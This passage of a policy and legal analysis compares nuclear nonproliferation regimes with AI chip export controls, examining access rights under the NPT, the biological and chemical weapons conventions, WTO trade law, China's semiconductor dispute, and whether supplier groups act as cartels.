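| Trust | Provide access on safe terms, as well as preventing harm and answering for decisions | States that depend on the chokepoint and meet the terms | The technology, or a substitute such as computing time or money |

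### Proposals that exchange benefits for control

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed the trust in a practical form. O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, modelled the plan on Atoms for Peace, the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower offered to promote the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. The United States and its allies would make three commitments:

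- They would regulate the most capable AI systems at home, under common standards aimed only at catastrophic risks.
- The states that gain most from AI would contribute to programmes that share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South.
- They would use export controls and other tools to keep non-members from undercutting the first two commitments.

The parts are meant to support one another. Shared benefits compensate a country for accepting safety rules, and a member that breaks the rules risks losing its supply of advanced hardware. Most states willing to accept the package could join. O'Keefe wants the likely recipients to help shape the package from the beginning and to decide which benefits would attract them. He includes benefit-sharing "to legitimize" the whole package. Unlike the present chip controls, the first commitment would also restrain American developers.

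O'Keefe recognises the main difficulty, which is that a country could join, receive chips and the weights of a powerful model, and then leave with both. His list of possible benefits also includes cash, subsidised use of models, and computing capacity reserved for running them, all of which are harder for a departing country to keep than chips.

But these safer benefits also leave the recipient more dependent. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, compares three things that leading states could share. Development resources such as computing power would most help a country that wants to build its own AI, but they raise the greatest worries about proliferation. Access to finished systems is easier to arrange. Money gives recipients the most flexibility, though it may do little to increase their influence over how AI develops. The paper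 also asks whether sharing programmes are necessary at all, since users in more than 150 countries have already downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times. If they are not, a claim to access matters mostly for the newest chips and models, which suppliers are least willing to share.

Later proposals differ in how firm a claim to chips they would give states that comply. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which parties would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that a new international AI agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. A state that later came into compliance could be reassessed. The restriction would cover only about one chip in 400,000. Belfield thinks it would be effective because such chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile for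 long.

This would give excluded states a known test and a way back in, which they lack now. The parties would promise not to sell chips to states that fail the test. States that pass would be allowed to buy them, but the promise would not oblige anyone to sell to them. Belfield expects critics to attack the agreement as they attack the NPT, for dividing states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. He mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as big buyers that might resent it.

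*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a full trust by combining limits on dangerous capabilities with technology transfer, training and a share of the economic gains. In July 2026 the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2026) also linked limits to access, predicting that no binding agreement on extreme AI risks will win broad support unless it includes access. Its examples include pooled regional computing and help with adapting open models, such as Switzerland's Apertus, neither of which requires a supplier to hand over its best chips.

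A claim to access is worth little if the supplier can cancel it at will. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, an American export-control directive in June 2026 required the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, including customers abroad who had done nothing to lose their access, until the government lifted the controls.

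In Hohfeld's terms, those customers needed an immunity as well as a claim. Four months earlier, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) had asked the G7 for something similar in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*. They proposed "enforceable guarantees" of access to computing power, data, models and platforms, supported by binding access rights, continuity clauses and jointly governed infrastructure. Joint infrastructure may be the most important of these, because a supplier can break a clause more easily than it can switch off a data centre it doesn't control. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* considers a simpler exchange, in which the United States would assure countries of access to frontier AI in return for safety and security commitments. It lists trust in American assurances as a major obstacle.

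Some advocates of wider access don't appeal to a duty. Shekhar, an Indian policy specialist who criticised the AI Diffusion Rule, urges Washington to help countries such as India and Brazil because it would gain allies and markets. He suggests that it could ask in return for cooperation on AI safety, but also for data, duty-free entry for American products, or less reliance on Chinese imports. This approach might bring more chips to India than any theory of trusteeship would. But Washington would keep the privilege of refusing to supply chips, and could cut off a country over a tariff dispute even if that country had not misused any.

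### The best argument for accepting control on these terms

Excluded states also gain when suppliers keep dangerous technology from those who would misuse it. But they can reasonably complain that they give up technology for everyone's safety while the suppliers keep the benefits and make the decisions.

Duties owed to the excluded states would answer that complaint. A supplier with a duty to prevent harm could not relax its controls whenever a sale became profitable, or exempt its own companies when they posed the same danger. If it also had to give reasons and submit to review, a refused buyer could learn why it was refused and try to fix the problem. If suppliers also had a duty to provide access, a country that met the safety conditions could demand a share of the benefits without first offering tariff cuts or diplomatic support. The suppliers would still hold the chokepoint, but on terms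 that a state without one could have agreed to in advance. Similarly, in 1995 the NPT's parties endorsed full-scope safeguards alongside promises about peaceful uses and disarmament.

Suppliers would gain too. If Bukovansky and colleagues are right that power depends partly on acceptance, a supplier with recognised duties can expect more help than one that relies on threats. Governments that receive computing capacity through the arrangement have a reason to stop smuggled chips in their ports, and less reason to pay for a rival supply chain. Because a supplier can hardly owe its best chips to a buyer whose use of them it cannot check, these governments would in return have to accept some form of data centre inspection, which no chip buyer has yet promised.

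## Is there a right to the technology that is withheld?

Whether an excluded state has a legal claim to a technology depends mainly on what the suppliers have signed. Nuclear suppliers that joined the NPT made promises about access in Article IV, though the parties still disagree about how much they promised. No supplier has made a comparable promise about chips. A state refused chips would have to base its claim on General Assembly resolutions, the right to development or trade law.

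### What the NPT's parties promised

Under the first paragraph of Article IV, as it appears in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of all parties to pursue peaceful nuclear energy, from research to production and use. They have this right "without discrimination", but must exercise it in keeping with Articles I and II, which forbid spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons. The wording implies that states already had this right. In Hohfeld's terms, it is closer to a privilege than to a claim, because Indonesia may build a power reactor without wronging anyone, but no other state has to sell it one.

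The second paragraph imposes a duty on all parties, who "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of nuclear equipment, materials and know-how for peaceful uses. Each party also has a right to take part in that exchange. Those "in a position to do so" must also help develop peaceful applications, with due consideration for the needs of developing areas. *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, from the Arms Control Association, argues that these are specific obligations and not merely a recognition of rights. The choice of verb supports this, because non-nuclear-weapon states also "undertake" not to acquire nuclear weapons, and suppliers can hardly treat that promise as binding but not their own.

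The treaty's preamble affirms that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology, including technological by-products of the nuclear powers' weapons work, "should be available for peaceful purposes to all Parties". A preamble creates no duties of its own, but lawyers use it to interpret the articles that do.

### How far the duty to facilitate goes

According to Maletta and colleagues, the Non-Aligned states argue that Article IV obliges suppliers to facilitate the fullest possible exchange, and that buyers have a right to training, research and material support "without discrimination". On this reading, accepting full-scope safeguards is the only condition a party must meet, and "without discrimination" means that every party that has met it should get the same access, whatever suppliers think of its government.

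The United States told the 2005 Review Conference that Article IV gives no unconditional right to nuclear technology. In its view, the supplier first has to judge whether a transfer fits the treaty's non-proliferation aims. This reading weakens the words "without discrimination", because a supplier that assesses every buyer by the same standard has treated them equally, even if it supplies a reactor to one and refuses another. Since the supplier makes the assessment, often from secret intelligence, a refused buyer would struggle to prove that it was held to a different standard.

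France took a position between these two in 2004. It argued that the right of access covers only non-sensitive items, but also that suppliers might need to relax "unduly stringent rules" on those items. This would give buyers something definite in exchange for giving up enrichment technology. But Article IV does not distinguish sensitive items from others, as the Non-Aligned parties have pointed out.

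The text of Article IV doesn't fully support either main reading. The words "without discrimination" appear in the first paragraph, on developing nuclear energy, and the Non-Aligned parties in effect read them into the second, on exchange. Article V shows that the drafters could promise supply on equal terms when they wanted to. It concerns peaceful nuclear explosions, which some governments in the 1960s hoped to use to dig canals and harbours. It promised non-nuclear-weapon parties the benefits "on a non-discriminatory basis", with the charge for the explosive devices to be "as low as possible". Article IV makes no promise as precise as this about reactors or centrifuges.

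But if the supplier's judgement were final, as the American reading seems to imply, a supplier could refuse every sale and still claim to comply with the duty to facilitate. States have to perform treaties in good faith, so a refusal needs a reason connected with proliferation. The most defensible reading is probably that a supplier may refuse a particular sale because it suspects the buyer, but may not cut off a party in good standing altogether or refuse a sale to protect its own reactor industry from a competitor.

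A state that hides nuclear material from inspectors weakens its own claim under Article IV of the NPT. In 1995 the treaty's parties agreed that states must exercise the Article IV right in conformity with Article III, on safeguards, as well as Articles I and II.

A buyer refused technology has no easy remedy under the NPT. The treaty has no court, and although the buyer can complain at a review conference, the supplier that refused it can block any finding there.

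### The biological and chemical conventions

Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, repeats the NPT's formula almost word for word. Its parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful use of biological agents and toxins. They must also apply the convention without hampering one another's economic or technological development. However, the convention has no inspectorate, so suppliers have less evidence than in the nuclear case that a buyer can be trusted.

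Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, contains the same duty to facilitate exchange and also limits export controls. Parties may not maintain "among themselves" any restrictions on peaceful trade in chemicals that are incompatible with their obligations under the convention, including restrictions under other international agreements. This limit applies more directly to supplier regimes than anything in the NPT. In August 1992 the members of the Australia Group, the supplier regime in this field, promised to review their measures with the aim of lifting them for parties in full compliance. The group still publishes common control lists. Its members can answer that the convention also forbids them to help anyone make chemical weapons, so a control that prevents such help is compatible with their obligations.

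Governments that support China's resolutions on peaceful uses regard both promises as still to be fulfilled. The 2022 UN resolution welcomes a proposal for a mechanism to carry out Article X and a call for a plan of action on Article XI.

### From weapons treaties to all technology

Each of these articles covers only its own field. A nuclear research institute could perhaps argue that AI chips for modelling a reactor core are "equipment" for the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The argument seems untested, and it would cover only chips that the institute reserved for that work. Everyone else who wants chips needs a broader right, which China has tried to establish through its resolutions.

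The 2022 resolution joins the two paragraphs of Article IV of the NPT. The first gives parties an "inalienable" right to develop nuclear energy, and the second gives them a right to take part in exchange, without calling it inalienable. The resolution recognises "the inalienable right of all States to participate in the fullest possible exchange" for peaceful purposes. It omits the words "nuclear energy", so the right covers any technology. It also changes "All the Parties" to "all States", so a state can have the right without having promised anything in return.

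Taken literally, this would help Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, as much as it would help Indonesia, a treaty member. It fits badly with the Non-Aligned parties' own demand that suppliers send nothing nuclear to non-members without full-scope safeguards.

The duty has also become vaguer. The NPT's parties "undertake to facilitate" exchange, whereas the resolution only "urges" states to promote cooperation. It also urges them not to maintain restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken", wording that closely follows the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the convention, the phrase refers to the convention's own obligations, but in a resolution about technology in general it refers to whatever each state has agreed elsewhere, and the suppliers have agreed nothing comparable on chips. In Hohfeld's terms, the sponsors have described a claim but have not identified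 anyone who owes the corresponding duty.

Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can only make recommendations on such subjects, but its repeated resolutions may still serve as evidence of customary law, which arises when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice considered decades of Assembly resolutions declaring the use of such weapons illegal. It found that they did not establish a rule, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained.

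China's resolutions are even weaker evidence, because most of the governments that would owe the duty opposed the first three. State practice also counts against such a right, since the governments of countries that produce sensitive technology, including China, routinely require licences to export it.

### Does the right to development cover chips?

The Declaration on the Right to Development, which the Assembly adopted in 1986 by 146 votes to 1 with 8 abstentions, had much wider support. It describes development as an inalienable human right of every person and all peoples, and holds that states have a duty to cooperate in "eliminating obstacles to development".

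Writing on Völkerrechtsblog in June 2026, Shivam Kumar, a law student at the University of Allahabad, argued that the right to development should apply to chips. His example was the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Most of the Global South fell into the middle tier, where a country could import about 50,000 advanced chips between 2025 and 2027 before further licence requirements applied. He argued that if one state can ration the computing power a modern economy needs, it can cancel other countries' right to development by executive order.

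This is a serious moral complaint, but it has the same legal weakness as China's resolutions, because the declaration is also a recommendation. The United States cast the only vote against it and Japan abstained, so two of the states that now control chokepoints in the chip industry withheld their consent from the beginning. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights does contain a binding right to development, but only African states are parties to it.

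Even a binding right to development would not settle how many chips a country needs, or whether older ones would do. A government short of chips might also be short of electricity and engineers, and then the licence would not be the main obstacle. The right is more useful as a reason for suppliers to consider poor countries' losses than as a claim to any particular machine. Kumar concedes that the declaration has not prevented arrangements that cancel the right it protects.

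### What the GATT forbids

Trade law offers a different kind of claim. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO), doesn't require any country to sell anything, but it does limit governments' power to stop their firms from selling. A chip buyer with a willing seller can therefore complain that a government has interfered with the sale, without needing a right to the technology.

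Articles I and XI matter most here. Under Article I, the most-favoured-nation rule, any advantage that a member gives to goods going to one country must also go to like goods for every other member. The rule expressly covers the "rules and formalities" of exporting. Article XI bars members from prohibiting or restricting exports to other members through quotas, "export licences" or other measures, except duties and similar charges.

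On a plain reading, the American chip controls break both the GATT's rule against discriminating between trading partners (Article I) and its rule against export restrictions (Article XI). The same processor may need a licence for export to Shanghai but not to Munich, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security may refuse the licence. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) counts chip controls among the policies that could violate the norm of non-discrimination in trade. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) reviews eight decades of disputes and finds little case law. No panel, the WTO's equivalent of a trial court, seems ever to have decided whether a security-based export control violates Article I.

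Jaffe takes this as a sign that governments expect the Article I argument to lose. He notes that the United States, the European Union and Japan did not use it when they challenged China's restrictions on rare earth exports. That example shows little, since China's quotas then applied to all foreign buyers. The complainants objected that China favoured its own industry, not that it favoured one foreign country over another.

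The precedents on Article XI are more helpful to China. In 1988 a panel found that Japan had restricted semiconductor exports merely by taking up to three months to issue licences. A later panel, ruling on Indian import licences, held that any system in which officials may refuse a licence is a restriction. The United States could reply that "export licences" in Article XI means licences for sharing out a quota. But the WTO's guidance lists controls on weapons and nuclear material among the restrictions that governments must justify under an exception, which suggests that Article XI covers security controls.

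### The security exception

Article XXI allows a member to take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided that the action falls into one of three categories:

- It relates to fissionable materials or the materials from which they come.
- It relates to traffic in arms, or to traffic in other goods "carried on directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment".
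- The member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

Nuclear suppliers therefore have a category written for them, while chip suppliers have to use one of the others. A separate paragraph protects action that members take under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security, which they could cite for controls required by Resolution 1540.

The United States has long maintained that the words "which it considers" in the GATT's security exception let the government invoking it decide whether it applies. The GATT's members came close to accepting this in 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained about American export licences that discriminated against Eastern Europe. Czechoslovakia warned that almost everything could be an element of "war potential", so an exception for it would have no limit. Pakistan, which now votes for China's resolutions, spoke in support of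 the United States. The members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1 without examining whether the licences broke Article I.

The WTO reached its first ruling on the exception only in 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. After it seized Crimea, Russia had restricted road and rail traffic carrying Ukrainian goods across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that the panel could not review measures it had taken for its own security, and the United States also told the panel that it had no authority to review such a defence. The panel disagreed, and divided the exception into parts:

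- The panel decides, on the facts, whether there was a war or other emergency at the time.
- The government decides what its essential security interests are, but it must do so in good faith.
- The government also decides whether its measure was necessary. The panel checks only that the measure has some plausible connection with those interests.

Russia won because the conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency, but other governments could fail the same test. In 2020 a panel partly rejected Saudi Arabia's defence, since its refusal to prosecute a pirate broadcaster had no plausible connection with protecting the country from terrorism. In December 2022 two panels ruled against the United States, in disputes over its tariffs on steel and aluminium and over its labelling of goods from Hong Kong. The Hong Kong panel required a "breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations between states, and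 found that American concern about human rights in Hong Kong did not meet that standard.

By that standard the United States would have trouble calling its rivalry with China an emergency, because the two governments still negotiate and their countries trade on an enormous scale. Jaffe thinks Washington would do better with the category for military supplies, citing reports that the Chinese military has obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls. That defence is easy to accept for a chip bound for a weapons laboratory but harder for one bound for a hospital, because nobody sells chips to a hospital "for the purpose of" supplying an army. The United States would have to rely on military-civil fusion to argue that sales to civilian buyers supply the army indirectly. No panel has yet interpreted this category in a contested case, so nobody knows how broadly "indirectly" applies.

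China would probably also cite the American statements about staying ahead in technology. These may help it less than it hopes, because a panel that asks only for a plausible connection with security would not strike down a control just because the government also had a commercial motive.

### China's complaint and where it stands

China opened its case, *US – Semiconductors* (DS615), on 12 December 2022, three days after the steel ruling and nine days before the Hong Kong one. It requested consultations, the compulsory first stage of a WTO dispute. China alleges breaches of the GATT's Articles I and XI, its rules on publishing and administering trade regulations, and the WTO agreements on investment, patents and services. It also argues that the United States controls about 2,800 items while the international regimes cover about 1,800, and cites the difference as evidence that Washington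 has gone beyond security.

Much of the complaint concerns the foreign direct product rule. Kanth (2022), in *Trade*, reports that at a WTO meeting that November China accused Washington of forcing other members to break WTO rules and trespassing on their sovereign rights. This may be China's best political point, but the law is unclear because governments normally use Article XI against a country that restricts its own exports, and here the United States restricts Taiwan's. Jaffe leaves the question to later research.

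The United States agreed to consultations but did not accept that the WTO could rule on the dispute. It let Taiwan join them but turned down a similar request from Russia. When it accepted Taiwan's request, its ambassador to the WTO, Pagán (2023), repeated that national security issues are "not susceptible to review or capable of resolution by WTO dispute settlement".

China has since revised the complaint three times, most recently in January 2025, after the United States introduced new controls the previous month. Jaffe wrote in 2026 that it had still not gone to a panel. China could have asked for a panel after 60 days without a settlement, and the United States could not have prevented one for long. The Chinese commerce ministry still makes the accusation in public. In June 2026 it urged Washington to stop "discriminatory measures against China", according to Xinhua's *China says U.S.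 abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026).

One likely reason for the delay is that a victory would have little effect. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of its members. Washington did so for the hundredth time in 2026, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, and because no one can hear the appeal, the panel's ruling does not become binding. Third World Network reports that the United States did this after China won a case about American tax credits for clean energy.

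China may also not want a clear ruling. If a panel found that discretionary export licences violate Article XI, China would have to defend its own licensing of rare earths under the same security exception.

The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) asks members to adopt an authoritative interpretation of Article XXI, the security exception. Under the proposed text, quoted in *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), an adjudicator "would not review" a member's use of the exception and would only note it. Three quarters of the members would have to support the interpretation. If they adopted it, the United States could end China's complaint by invoking security, and China could end any American complaint about Chinese rare earths in the same way.

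### How strong the claim is for each technology

The claim to nuclear technology is the strongest in principle. A party to the NPT that complies with its safeguards agreement can hold suppliers to a binding duty to cooperate. It cannot demand a particular reactor or centrifuge from a particular country, and its claim to enrichment technology is weaker than its claim to medical isotopes. Parties to the biological and chemical conventions have a similar claim in those fields, and the chemical claim is somewhat firmer because that convention expressly limits restrictions.

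No state has a legal right to chip technology, but China has a respectable argument that the United States is not allowed to block its purchases. Jaffe calls the question "a surprisingly close call". The argument is good on Articles I and XI and doubtful on the security exception, and China has no reliable way to enforce a ruling.

A country that is not a military rival of the United States would have a better case than China. Kumar slightly overstates the problem in writing that middle-tier countries had no international forum where they could contest their classification. Kenya belongs to the WTO, and could file the same complaint if the United States refused chips to Kenyan universities. The United States could not plausibly describe its relations with Kenya as an emergency, and would need evidence that the chips were likely to reach a foreign army. But even if Kenya won, it would have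 trouble enforcing the ruling, because the WTO relies on the winner restricting trade with the loser, and Kenya buys too little from the United States for that to hurt.

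## Do suppliers behave as a cartel, and how much do they withhold?

A country with no legal claim to a technology can still object to how its sellers behave. Critics who call the suppliers a cartel usually mean that they collude for their own benefit and that buyers get too little as a result. These charges need different evidence, because suppliers might collude yet withhold very little, and a government acting alone, as the United States often does with chips, can withhold a great deal.

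### What a cartel has to do

In diplomacy, "cartel" often means any closed club of suppliers. The NSG is one by that definition, because its members choose who joins, but then the word adds nothing to the complaint about exclusion. Economists mean suppliers who agree to restrict output or fix terms for their own gain. Such agreements tend to fall apart, because each member can earn more by quietly selling extra while the others hold back. A cartel that lasts therefore usually does five things:

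- It limits how much its members sell.
- It fixes the terms of sale, above all the price.
- It keeps new sellers out of the market.
- It catches and punishes members who cheat.
- It leaves its members better off than competition would.

The nuclear industry once had a cartel like this. In 1972 uranium producers from Canada, France, South Africa and Australia, together with the British mining company Rio Tinto-Zinc, began meeting to set minimum prices, share out sales and decide in advance who would win contracts. They aimed to raise the price of uranium, not to keep it from anyone who might build a bomb.

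### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The NSG sets no quotas for reactors, uranium or machine tools. It comes closest to limiting supply in enrichment and reprocessing, where members have agreed to restrain exports. Members have also agreed to require safeguards, physical protection and a promise of peaceful use. But each member sets its own prices, and a buyer can't avoid the conditions by offering more money.

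The restraint on enrichment also keeps out new sellers, because a country that can't buy the technology must develop it alone before it can sell enriched fuel. This benefits the established enrichers. Membership may also matter commercially. Hibbs (2017), in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group*, reports that India wants to join the group partly to help its firms enter the international supply chain for nuclear power. He suggests that China may oppose India's membership partly because India could become a rival exporter of reactors. Still, newcomers have entered the reactor market. South Korea, which imported its first reactors, won a contract in 2009 to build four in the United Arab Emirates.

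The group is weakest at punishing cheats. Hibbs describes two members that made sales which others thought broke the 1992 rule on full-scope safeguards:

- Russia sold power reactors to India, claiming that an agreement from 1988 exempted the sale. The United States asked for proof that the agreement had included a commercial contract. Russia gave none and went ahead.
- In 2001 Russia also sent fuel to India's Tarapur reactors under an exception for urgent safety needs. Nearly every other member thought this broke the guidelines. Russia suspended the supply in 2004 but resumed it in 2006, when few objected.
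- China joined the group in 2004 without disclosing any plan to sell Pakistan more reactors. In 2010 it announced two more, and claimed that an earlier agreement covered them. It offered no proof either, and the members eventually stopped pursuing the matter.

Neither country lost its seat or was penalised. Russia's suspension in 2004 may show that disapproval has some effect, but the effect lasted only two years.

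There is also little sign of cartel profits. Hibbs observes that Russia and China were signing nuclear cooperation agreements with scores of countries while nuclear firms in North America, Europe and Japan faced crises that threatened their survival. A working cartel would have divided those customers among its members. Commercial interest has also pushed members to sell more. The United States, France and Russia all hoped to sell nuclear equipment to India when they pressed the group to exempt India from the safeguards rule.

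### Denial notices

The group most resembles a cartel in its use of denial notices. When one government refuses a sale, it notifies the other members, who consult it before selling to the same buyer. According to Maletta and colleagues, members also discuss refusals and smuggling attempts at an Information Exchange Meeting. In an ordinary market, competitors who told one another which customers they had turned away would soon attract scrutiny from competition authorities.

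A cartel member turns down a low offer because it expects a higher one, or because the other members have promised it a different customer. A Swedish toolmaker whose government blocks a sale, by contrast, gets nothing in return. The notice of the refusal only makes it less likely that a South Korean rival will take the order, which helps strict suppliers commercially but doesn't raise anyone's prices.

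For the buyer, the result can be much like that of a cartel. If Sweden has misjudged the buyer, it passes its mistake on to the other 47 members, and the buyer may never see the evidence. The remedy for a cartel is to make the sellers compete, but nuclear suppliers who competed freely would do so partly by asking buyers fewer questions. In the 1980s, Iraq found many sellers who asked few questions. A better remedy for mistaken denials would be to let buyers contest them.

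### The American, Dutch and Japanese chip controls

The three governments have published no joint agreement on chips. They apparently agreed in 2023 to restrict some of the same machines, but nobody has produced evidence of shared quotas or common terms of sale.

Semiconductor controls do much more than the Nuclear Suppliers Group's to keep out new sellers. Nuclear suppliers restrict enrichment technology because it can produce bomb material, and limiting competition in the fuel market is mostly a side effect. A country needs chipmaking machines to become a seller of chips, so denying them to China holds back future competitors of Nvidia and TSMC as well as the Chinese army, regardless of which Washington means to target.

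The United States also has better means than the NSG of keeping its partners in line. It exempted the Netherlands and Japan from its extended rule on foreign-made equipment in December 2024 because they had controls of their own, so a partner that relaxed its controls would risk losing the exemption. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that one proposal before the Senate would go further and compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions. This looks more like one powerful supplier putting pressure on two others than a cartel policing itself.

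The export controls have mostly cost chip firms money. When the US government began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, the company took a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter of 2025, mainly for inventory it could no longer sell. Its chief executive then lobbied for months to have the rules relaxed. Chip firms lose less than the value of their lost Chinese sales, though, because a company that can't meet demand elsewhere can sell many of the same chips to other customers.

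American companies that buy chips gain more clearly from the chip controls than those that sell them. The buyers face fewer Chinese bidders for scarce processors and weaker Chinese competitors in AI. The controls differ from a sellers' cartel, which exploits its buyers, because they favour one group of buyers over another at some cost to the sellers.

### The January 2026 rule and the 25 percent charge

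In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 processor to China. A legal summary on JD Supra describes the condition as a 25 percent fee for the US government. The exact terms, which are in two separate documents, matter because a government that sells permission to buy a restricted product seems to be doing what critics accuse suppliers of.

The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued on 15 January 2026 contains no fee. The case-by-case review that it introduced covers chips below set limits on processing power and memory speed, which the H200 meets. To qualify, an exporter must certify, among other things, that:

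- the processing power it sends to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of what it has shipped for use in the United States in the same product, counted from the product's launch
- the sale will not delay any American customer's order, or divert factory capacity from chips for American users
- the chips are not for military use, and the buyer will screen anyone who uses them remotely
- an independent American laboratory has tested the shipment in the United States.

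For a single model, the 50 percent limit in effect caps the number of chips. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users, it could send up to half a million to China. Meeting the conditions only qualifies an application for review, and it may still be refused.

The charge is a 25 percent duty on imports of certain advanced chips into the United States. A presidential proclamation imposed it the previous day, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs and several other domestic uses are exempt. The law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* therefore describes the duty as falling on chips "not intended for use in the United States".

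An import duty can raise money from sales to China because the new licensing policy routes the chips through the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the policy covers only exports from the United States, and a direct shipment from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of refusal. The chips must therefore enter the United States for testing, where they incur the duty, before they go on to China. The proclamation also rules out the refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the chips are taxed on entry instead.

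The duty is hard to defend as a security measure. Collecting a quarter of a chip's value for the US Treasury doesn't make the chip any less dangerous in China, and chips that are already safe enough to sell there don't need the charge. The proclamation justifies the duty by citing America's dependence on foreign chips, but it exempts most of the imports that American users depend on.

The volume limit is better explained as a way to keep the United States ahead of China in computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the conditions are meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". Someone who fears the military use of AI could reasonably care about the total number of chips, but the limit rises with American purchases, not with any estimate of what would be dangerous.

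Neither measure makes the three governments a cartel. Washington set the limit alone and shares none of the money with the Netherlands or Japan. It is more like a single dominant seller that limits its sales to a rival and charges for access, except that Washington takes the charge from its own companies' trade.

| Test | Nuclear Suppliers Group | American, Dutch and Japanese chip controls |
|---|---|---|
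| Agreed limits on supply | Partly: restraint on enrichment and reprocessing, no quotas | Partly: similar limits on some machines; the 50 percent limit is American only |
| Agreed terms | Yes on safeguards and security, no on price | No published common terms |
| Barriers to new sellers | Partly: for enrichment more than for reactors | Yes: the controls hold back Chinese chipmakers |
| Catching and punishing cheats | Denial notices, but no penalties | American pressure on partners, no joint system |
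| Gains to members | A level field for strict suppliers, no sign of cartel profits | Losses for many chip firms; gains for the US government and American chip buyers |

The NSG is therefore not a cartel in the economist's sense, although its members do restrict supply together on enrichment and may profit from it. The chip controls are more self-interested, but they involve too little agreement to be a cartel. China's complaint is stronger as a charge that one country abuses its dominance.

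### How often nuclear suppliers refuse

Suppliers who don't collude for profit may still withhold a lot, but the NSG maintains that its members withhold little. In a 2022 document quoted by Maletta and colleagues, it stated that "few NPT parties have been refused" listed items, and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards.

Nobody outside the group can check this. According to Maletta and colleagues, the NSG does not collect or publish figures on the licences its members approve or deny. Members see one another's denial notices, so the statement may rest on good information, but it includes neither the number of refusals nor the names of the parties refused. "Few" would be accurate if suppliers had refused only five of the treaty's parties, even if they had done so hundreds of times.

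The European Union publishes better figures, but they cover all dual-use goods together. Its members denied 813 export licences in 2022, and Maletta and colleagues put the value of those denials at 0.04 percent of the EU's goods exports to the rest of the world. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives 487 denials for 2024, worth €0.2 billion, or 0.01 percent of such exports.

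These percentages understate how often governments refuse, because most of Europe's exports, such as cars and cheese, need no dual-use licence. The denials were worth about a quarter of one percent of the €77.6 billion in trade that governments had to authorise in 2024, which is a fairer comparison. Much of that trade went out under general permits, without officials reviewing each sale. Governments issued 18,549 individual licences that year. If all the denials were of individual applications, governments refused roughly one in 39 of them.

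That rate is still low, and it matches the single-digit percentage that China's foreign ministry attributed to its critics. Nuclear goods were the largest category among the individual and general authorisations, at 22 percent of their value, and China was the largest destination, at 25 percent. European suppliers evidently don't refuse Chinese buyers routinely. But the average denied sale was worth about €400,000, compared with €1.3 million for the average individual licence, and the lack of a cheap part can delay an expensive factory.

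A low refusal rate also can't show how many sales never reached a licensing office. A manufacturer that expects a refusal won't spend months on the paperwork, and a buyer that expects one will order elsewhere or drop the project. An extremely strict system could therefore record very few denials. The figures also omit orders that buyers cancelled because a licence took too long. The fall from 813 to 487 may mean that governments became more generous or that firms stopped submitting hopeless applications.

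### Why civil nuclear programmes fail

Another way to estimate the damage is to ask why countries that want nuclear power don't get it. Maletta and colleagues review four studies on this, one of which covers 166 countries. The studies mostly attribute success or failure to the country's own politics and economics, and to outside shocks such as nuclear accidents. They tend not to treat the NSG or national export controls as important factors.

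A power reactor earns its vendor billions and ties the buyer to that vendor for decades, so exporters compete to sell them. According to Hibbs, by 2017 China had sought to lay the basis for nuclear cooperation with, or exports to, Egypt, Ghana, Kenya and Sudan, among others, and Russia hoped to sell plants to Bangladesh and Jordan. A government that can't pay for a reactor or connect it to a reliable grid would gain little from looser controls.

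But the studies are about power stations, which suppliers seldom refuse to countries in good standing. Critics complain more about refusals of enrichment technology and dual-use machines, and a country denied both can still run a successful reactor on imported fuel. A study that leaves export controls out of its explanation also hasn't shown that they have no effect. To detect an effect, researchers would have to compare similar countries that faced different controls, which is hard without the refusal data.

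### Trade and export controls

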